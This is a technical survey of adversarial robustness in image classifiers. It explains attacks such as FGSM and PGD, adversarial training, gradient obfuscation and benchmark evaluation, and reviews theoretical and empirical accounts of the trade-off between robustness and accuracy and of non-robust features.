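# Spectral and information-theoretic accounts of adversarially robust features in neural networks

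## Adversarial attacks, features and the measures used to study them

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Neural networks trained only for accuracy on ordinary images have almost none. An attacker who knows the network can usually compute a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but turns a correct label into a wrong one. Training on images altered in this way gives a network a fair amount of resistance but somewhat reduces its accuracy on unaltered images, and the resulting network seems to rely on different properties of the image. Spectral accounts try to define those properties using eigenvectors and frequencies, while information-theoretic accounts use measures of how much can be learned about one random quantity from another.

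### Perturbations and threat models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err and limited in size by a stated norm (a rule for measuring the overall magnitude of a list of numbers). Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a network receives it as a list x of 3,072 numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of 3,072 numbers, to x.

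Most studies measure the size of δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ₂ norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm and a maximum size ε together define a threat model. The usual one on CIFAR-10 is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. On the 0 to 255 colour scale, this lets the attacker raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ₂ limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

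Each threat model allows changes that the other forbids. Moving every value by the full 8 steps produces an ℓ₂ length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ limit. An attacker with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 could instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Resistance to one kind of attack carries over only partly to the other, so a claim that a network is robust means little without a stated threat model. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a vision transformer (a network design borrowed from language models) against ℓ∞ attacks, and it classified 73.68% of test images correctly under ℓ₂ attacks of size 0.5. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 86.06% with a larger transformer prepared for the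 ℓ₂ setting.

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. This is a strict measure, since an image counts as a failure if even one allowed perturbation causes a misclassification.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the same idea in a form that a training algorithm can use. Ordinary training lowers the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y. The adversarial risk lets the attacker move first:

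ρ(θ) = E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε

Here E is the average over images and their labels. If L is 1 when the predicted label is wrong and 0 when it is right, the adversarial risk equals one minus the robust accuracy.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so attackers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the image. The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. From each number the attacker keeps only the sign, and then moves every colour value by the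 full ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss really were linear near x, no allowed perturbation could raise it further.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage done by such faint changes by the number of inputs over which small effects add up. A single linear unit multiplies its n inputs by weights of average magnitude m and adds up the results. An FGSM perturbation pushes every term in the same direction, so the output shifts by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights all have the same magnitude, the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Consistent with this explanation, they found that one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. Training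 on random noise of the same size reduced that figure only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

Real networks are probably not that linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces of a network between an image and its adversarial counterpart and found many of them, with more along FGSM directions than along random ones. FGSM remains a good attack method, but the linear explanation behind it is at best approximate.

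Where the loss curves, several short steps do better than one long one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss in spite of its name, starts from a random point inside the allowed region around x. It takes a step of size α in the sign direction of the current gradient, pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value (the projection, Π), and repeats:

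xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

A colour value that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the next step of 2 would take it to 109, the projection sets it to 108.

Adversarial training applies this attack to each batch of images using the network's current weights. It then replaces the images with their perturbed versions, keeps the labels unchanged, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Because this changes the network, the next batch needs new attacks. PGD approximates the maximum in ρ(θ), and the weight updates reduce the average. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the loss is smooth and the maxima are exact. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily during training.

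Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255, had a standard accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture trained on natural images. It correctly labelled 45.8% of the test images under a 20-step attack. The training attack has to be strong. Networks they trained on FGSM images at this ε overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

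### Gradient obfuscation and the need for several attacks

The 45.8% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM and 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, so relying on either of those attacks would have overestimated its robustness. Random restarts make PGD stronger because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region, and each run climbs only one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy for a robust network against a 100-step attack with one start, and 89.3% with twenty starts, where the attack counted as successful if any start succeeded.

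A worse problem arises when the gradients are misleading, because an attack that relies on them then makes the model seem more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this gradient obfuscation and described three ways a defence can cause it. The gradients can be missing or wrong, vary at random between evaluations, or vanish or explode in a very deep computation. For example, if a defence rounds all colour values before they reach the network, PGD gets no signal, because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the output and ignore it when computing the gradient, which works because a rounded image is nearly the same as the original. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, which is called expectation over transformation.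 Athalye and colleagues used such methods to examine nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven depended on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up, with 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. The first is that a one-step attack does better than an iterated attack, which is strictly stronger and so has probably got stuck. The second is that an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with full access. The third is that an attack fails on some images even with no limit on ε. Such an attack could replace the image altogether, so it must be faulty. The fourth is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search has missed,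 and the fifth is that a larger ε does not bring more successes.

Showing none of the five signs is weaker evidence for a defence than many later papers assumed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that shows none of them and works by injecting random noise into a network's weights. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an adversarially trained network without the noise scored 50.94% under PGD at ε = 4/255. One version with the noise scored 60.38%, about nine points higher. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, that version scored only 42.62%, about eight points below the network without noise.

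Because of this history, the field has settled on a fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different loss functions, the third (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth (Square Attack) searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 images in 100, with 30 in common. Either attack alone would give an estimate of 60% robust accuracy, but together they show that it is at most 50%. Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune, a defender cannot weaken it by accident. It still gives only an estimate, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025)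 provides independent support, having obtained almost identical accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a different attack derived from a reformulation of adversarial training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares its 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 with ordinary classifiers. The most robust model has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it labels about 18 in every 100 test images correctly only when they are not attacked. The best ordinary classifier has a standard accuracy of 99.50%. Differences in architecture account for part of the gap in standard accuracy, but the robust models still averaged 7.59 points lower than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. Wu and colleagues report a slightly different balance, with 95.76% standard and 74.97%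 robust accuracy.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claims a higher figure, 76.63%, for a defence that randomises its computation and needs no adversarial training. The figure comes from a variant of AutoAttack for random defences. RobustBench excludes such defences because, as Huang and colleagues note, adaptive attacks have so often broken them. The figure therefore does not belong in the same ranking, and given the episodes above, it deserves some caution until outsiders have attacked the model.

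### Features, eigenvectors and mutual information

A feature is a real-valued function of the input, such as the average brightness of a picture or the output of a single unit deep inside a network. A representation is a list of features, usually all the outputs of one layer. The last layer of a typical classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features before it. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w. The largest shift an attacker can cause in it is ε times the sum of the absolute weights when the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm is at most ε, and ε times the ℓ₂ norm of w when the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm is at most ε. Some features predict the label well on natural images but not under allowed perturbations, and the literature calls these non-robust.

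Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the record on RobustBench by taking an adversarially trained network and suppressing small variations of its features around their average values. This made attacks considerably less effective and hardly changed the network's performance on ordinary images. It seems that the classifier needed little of the information in these small variations, though attackers could exploit much of it.

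Eigenvectors make it possible to say which directions of variation are large and which are small. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, so that Mv = λv; the number λ is its eigenvalue. Consider a cloud of four points in the plane, (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which is longer along the rising diagonal than along the falling one. Its covariance matrix, which holds the average squares and products of the coordinates, is

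M = [ 2.5  1.5 ; 1.5  2.5 ]

Multiplying (1, 1) by M gives (4, 4), and multiplying (1, −1) by M gives (1, −1). The two diagonals are therefore eigenvectors of M, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. These eigenvalues are the variances of the cloud along the two directions, so the standard deviations are 2 and 1.

A point's position along either diagonal is a feature of that point. An attacker who can move any point by an ℓ₂ distance of 1 can change this position by at most 1, which is half a standard deviation along the long diagonal and one standard deviation along the short one. If both features predicted a label equally well, a classifier would do better to rely on position along the long diagonal. Spectral accounts build on such comparisons, usually with a matrix other than the covariance of the raw inputs.

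Information theory starts from uncertainty instead. The entropy of a label Y, in bits, is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). If half the pictures in a set show cats and half show dogs, H(Y) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let a feature T take two values, "pointed ears" and "floppy ears", and let it match the label on 90% of the pictures of either animal. For someone who knows T, the uncertainty that remains is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between T and Y is the reduction:

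I(T; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

If an attacker scrambles T until it matches the label only half the time, I(T; Y) falls to zero. If the attacker instead reverses T, so that it matches on just 10% of the pictures, I(T; Y) stays at 0.53 bits, even though a classifier that relies on T is now wrong 90% of the time. Mutual information measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other but not the direction of the dependence, and any explanation of robustness that uses it has to account for this. Mutual information can also be measured between a feature and the whole input X. The information bottleneck is the proposal that a good representation keeps I(T; Y) high and I(T; X) low.

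Some evidence suggests that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier were more localised and easier to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was less sensitive to fine detail than a standard one. In one of their adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was highest when the final layer received only the nine leading eigenvector directions of the representation, and fell as they added more, though the pattern varied with the training recipe. Standard and adversarial training can use the same architecture and labelled pictures, and differ only in whether an attacker alters each picture first. Why does a network trained for robustness seem to use different features from one trained for accuracy?

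## Why a robust classifier may have to give up accurate features

A classifier may be able to predict the label almost perfectly by combining thousands of features, even if those features are so faint that an attacker can reverse every one. Training for accuracy would then favour these features, but training for robustness would have to discard them. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a small classification problem and proved that very high accuracy on it rules out robustness. The proof is sound, but it is much harder to tell whether photographs resemble this problem.

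### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, x₃, … (d features in all): independent and normal, with mean ηy and variance 1

Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 3/√d, or 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label about 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy does better to rely on the average.

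An ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from every weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then lies three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and its accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The strong feature, x₁, takes only the values 1 and −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot alter its sign. A classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

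Could some cleverer combination of the features score 99% on both counts? Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. For any classifier, let A be the probability that it contradicts both sources when x₁ and the weak features point to the same label. Let B be the probability that it sides with x₁ when they point to different labels. Without an attack, the weak features always point to the true label. The classifier therefore errs if it contradicts both sources when x₁ is right, or sides with x₁ when x₁ is wrong:

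standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label. The classifier is right only if it sides with x₁ when x₁ is right, or contradicts both sources when x₁ is wrong:

accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Suppose the standard error is at most δ. Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) shows that p²A/(1 − p) + pB is at most δp/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the accuracy under attack cannot exceed the same limit:

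robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only x₁ achieves. Going from that classifier to one with 99% standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points.

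The argument applies to every possible classifier, including one built with complete knowledge of the distribution, so more data cannot help. The attacker also does not need to know the classifier, because the same perturbation defeats all the accurate ones. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this may be why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

Once the attacker has moved the mean of each weak feature to the wrong side, any positive weight on that feature pushes the classifier, on average, toward the wrong label. For one common type of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weak features' weights to zero and gives accuracy p on both measures.

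Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. After adversarial training, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε, while ordinary training gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations. Later experiments with relabelled datasets tested more directly whether deep networks learn such features. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 92.20% after ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced it to 89.64% at ε = 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255.

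### Three explanations for the lost accuracy

This decline could have three causes, and each could account for part of it. Accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data itself, in which case the decline will remain no matter how much data is added or how much training methods improve. Alternatively, an accurate and robust classifier may exist, but there may be too few examples to find it. More data should then reduce the decline. Or there may be enough examples, but current training methods use them poorly. Better methods should then reduce the decline on the same data.

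Tsipras and colleagues reported one result that supports the first explanation. When they trained on only a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy, much as extra training examples would. With more images the benefit disappeared, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. If the gap came only from a shortage of data, it should have shrunk as the training set grew. But the experiment was limited to the full training sets, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images, and a robust classifier may need many more.

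### How far apart the classes are

If small changes could turn a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog into the same picture, no classifier could label both correctly under attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. An attacker who can move each image by up to ε can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart.

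The four datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs in nine broad classes). All distances in the table are ℓ∞ distances. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the figures with the original labels exclude a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

| Dataset | 2ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images after random relabelling |
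|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance between images of different classes exceeds 2ε. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by 54 of the 255 colour steps in at least one value, and an attacker who moves each image by 8 steps closes only 16 steps of that gap.

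Separation guarantees that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Suppose someone knew every image that each class could contain. A classifier could then assign each input to the nearest class. An unperturbed image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the correct class remains the nearest. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. This conclusion does not apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes overlap because its normally distributed features can take any value and x₁ is sometimes wrong.

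The argument is weakest where it generalizes from measured images to whole classes. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with d = 10,000. Any two inputs with opposite labels differ by a random amount in each weak feature, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest difference in any feature. Even the closest of some 600 million such pairs would typically be more than 4 apart, while the attacker can close a distance of only 0.12. The sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in the underlying distribution.

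The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, MNIST and CIFAR-10 remained separated by more than 2ε, even though nobody can predict random labels on new images. Separation in a sample therefore establishes only that some function fits those images robustly. Yang and colleagues reasonably read the smaller distances in that column as a sign that the real classes are unusually well separated. They accept that their measurements do not prove perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but think the test-set distances make high accuracy likely.

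They also trained networks with the test images included, and on CIFAR-10 these reached 100% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. An ordinary architecture can therefore represent such a classifier, but finding one without seeing the test images is harder. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained without them labelled 99.84% of training images and 83.51% of test images correctly. Under a ten-step PGD attack, these figures fell to about 93.5% and 43.51%, so most of the network's robustness on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

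Some of this failure comes from the training methods. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its perturbed version. Yang and colleagues combined it with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. With the same training images, this raised standard accuracy on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. A network trained with dropout but without adversarial training still had a higher standard accuracy, 96.66%.

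Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a more recent existence result in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compared the decision boundary of a robust classifier with that of the most accurate classifier possible, and showed that if the robust classifier can take any shape, the two boundaries lie within a distance proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. This bound is most informative when ε is small relative to the structure of the data, but in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues ε is twice the strength of the useful signal. A small shift of the boundary can also change the classification of many images if they lie close to it.

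### How many examples robustness requires

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem in which an accurate and robust classifier exists and asked how many examples a learner needs to find it. Each input is yθ plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d features, where y = ±1 is the label and θ is a vector of length √d that the learner does not know. As long as σ is below a constant times the fourth root of d, the learner can reach 99% standard accuracy from one example by multiplying it by its label and using the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

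With a million features, every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1, and σ = 10, the weights learned from one example are θ plus noise ten times as large. A new input still scores about 1,000,000 in favour of its correct label, with a standard deviation of about 100,000, because the errors in the weights are unrelated to the noise in the new input and largely cancel out.

An attacker can make them all count in the same direction. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 8 million, nearly all of it noise. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can lower the score by a quarter of that, about 2 million, which reverses almost every decision. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks to a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 290,000, which is too little to change the decision.

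Schmidt and colleagues showed that, in general, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for robust classification. They also proved that if the number of examples is smaller than this by more than a factor of about log d, the robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is on average hardly better than chance. This lower limit applies to both neural networks and linear classifiers, however much computing power is used.

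Unlike the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, this one has no trade-off once data are plentiful, because ε is smaller relative to the signal. Here each feature carries a signal of about 1, and the attacker can remove a quarter of it. In the other problem, the attacker can shift each feature by twice its signal, so even a precise estimate of the weights would not help.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every feature is either 1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, even under attack. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed to become robust on them. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10,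 so results on MNIST are a poor guide to results on colour photographs. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robust learning requires no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This can hold alongside the results above because the theorem compares the two kinds of learning on their worst distributions, where ordinary learning already needs many examples. Schmidt and colleagues compared them on a single distribution where ordinary learning needs very few.

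The need for more data explains low robust accuracy, but does not by itself explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes that loss to finite data as well. It proposes robust self-training, which adds unlabelled inputs to the robust training and provably removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. Yang and colleagues tried a version that used only labelled images, and it did not close the gap.

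Even unlimited data might not be enough to find a robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which ordinary learning is fast and the examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that uses the data only through averages can find one. The trade-off can therefore also persist when it isn't inherent in the data, though this explanation is not known to apply to photographs.

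### Larger datasets and larger models

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured directly how far scale helps. They adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the loss with a formula. For images of ideal quality it is

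L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and E the loss that no increase in either would remove. Guided by the fit, they trained a network on 500 million samples and reached 93.68% standard and 73.71% robust accuracy. Both figures are well above those of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

This progress does not rule out an inherent trade-off, because both networks could be far from the best achievable combination of accuracy and robustness. Ordinary classifiers have also improved over the same period. Bunzel finds that the newest robust models are closer to ordinary accuracy than the early ones were but are still well below it, particularly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten.

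The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. That is a long extrapolation, so Bartoldson and colleagues looked for a cause in the images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. If people classified correctly all the attacked test images that the network got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people is a tiny sample, but the finding suggests that an attack at ε = 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows.

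A classifier that judges pictures as people do would then have some unavoidable robust error. This part of the error comes from the choice of threat model and does not require giving up standard accuracy. The inference from separation is also weaker, because well-chosen changes of 8 colour steps can evidently make a person see something else, even though natural images of different classes may lie 54 steps apart.

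Larger networks do not reliably have a smaller trade-off. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports accuracies for networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with perturbations of increasing size. At the largest size, ε = 3 on that study's scale, a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters lost 9.1 points of standard accuracy, and a wider version with 68.9 million lost 11.3. A DenseNet with 25.0 million parameters lost only 7.0 points, while a VGG network with 138.4 million lost 16.1. Architecture evidently matters, and a larger network may not help because it has only the same images to learn from.

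Adding some kinds of training data can also reduce robustness. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which an example is hard if its useful signal is smaller than ε. In this model, adding hard examples to the training set raises standard accuracy on hard test inputs but lowers robust accuracy on them. Robust accuracy falls because, as in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the classifier learns from a signal that the attacker is strong enough to reverse.

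Two further studies report benefits from scale under different attacks. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more training data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size by 13.4%. The attacks were random changes, masks, corruptions and style shifts, so the result is weak evidence about worst-case perturbations. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines language models trained to detect spam, under an attack that searches for misleading strings of text. Larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to reduce attack success to 10%, about 0.03% for the largest against 0.3% for the smallest. Their ordinary accuracy stayed within two points of its starting value, so robustness to this attack on this task required little loss of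 accuracy.

For images, the loss of standard accuracy depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. In the ImageNet comparison, the ResNet-50 trained at ε = 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 79.28%, slightly above the ordinary network's 79.00%, and accuracy fell below the ordinary network's only at larger ε. An inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy would produce this pattern, since a stronger attacker can reverse more of the useful features. A shortage of training examples would also produce it, because the required number that Schmidt and colleagues derived grows with the square of ε. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a much larger set of real labelled images and training on increasing amounts of it at a fixed ε.

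## Features that predict the label but that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras and colleagues designed their weak features to predict the label but be reversible by an attacker. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain such features and that learning them makes networks vulnerable. If that is right, an adversarial perturbation adds a pattern that is associated with the wrong class in natural photographs. People do not see the pattern, but a second network should be able to learn from it, so the claim can be tested.

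### Definitions by correlation with the label

The definitions assume two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and features f with mean 0 and mean square 1.

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the minimum (strictly, the infimum) over all allowed perturbations δ of x.
- f is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

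When the two classes are equally common, E[ y · f(x) ] is the correlation between the feature and the label. The expectation with the minimum inside it is the correlation that remains after an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input.

With the numbers used earlier, the problem of Tsipras and colleagues contains both kinds of feature. The strong feature x₁ has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 with the label. The attacker can lower this only to 0.84, so x₁ is robustly useful. The average of the weak features, rescaled to mean square 1, has a correlation of 0.95, but the same attacker lowers this to −0.95.

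The definition also covers mixtures of a robust feature and a useless one, as Ilyas and colleagues credit Gabriel Goh with observing. Suppose a robust feature f has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and a useless feature g has a correlation of zero. Suppose also that an attacker can shift g by 2 without changing f. The feature (f + g)/√2 has a correlation of 0.64, which the attacker can push down to −0.78. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although all its information about the label comes from f. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition includes such mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule them out as an explanation, because a network that had learned only these mixtures would fail on new photographs.

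### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they recorded the outputs of the network's last layer before the class scores. They then picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its outputs in that layer as close as possible to those of x. They gave the altered image the label of x.

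The features that the robust network uses now have roughly the same values as in x. The other features should still come from the randomly chosen starting image, which is unrelated to the label, but the procedure cannot guarantee that the gradient steps don't change them.

Using standard methods, Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the rebuilt images and tested them on the original test images. As a control, they rebuilt the training set with a standard network as the filter. The attacks in the table are ℓ₂ attacks.

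| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from a robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The rise from 4.49% to 48.20% shows that whether ordinary training produces a brittle network depends on the data. In the control, images rebuilt from an ordinary network gave no robustness, so the rebuilding itself did not cause the rise. Networks of other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not merely encode the weights of the network used as the filter. Attacks with up to 2,500 PGD steps lowered the accuracy by no more than two points.

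Even so, most of the filter's robustness at ε = 0.5 did not transfer. Part of the loss comes from differences between the rebuilt and original images. At ε = 0.25, the network scored 62.49% on rebuilt test images and about 48% on the originals.

### Training on attacked images with the wrong labels

The better-known experiment keeps the non-robust features but makes the visible content of the images misleading. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ₂ norm, to make an ordinary network assign it to a target class, and then labeled the image with that class. A picture of a cat might therefore be labeled "deer" in the new training set. In one version of the dataset, the targets were random. In the other, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer".

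New networks trained on these images were tested on ordinary photographs with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, accuracy was 63.3% after training with random targets and 43.7% after training with fixed ones, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

These scores are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are arbitrary quirks of the network under attack. The new network would then have learned to link labels with patterns that do not occur in natural photographs, and would have done no better than guessing. The scores also count against the explanation that adversarial perturbations come from overfitting to a finite sample, because the test photographs were new.

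An attack may push visible features slightly toward the target class, and Goh found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of the test accuracy when targets are random. Visible features cannot account for the 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets, because they still point mainly to the original class, and a network that learned from them would misclassify test cats as deer.

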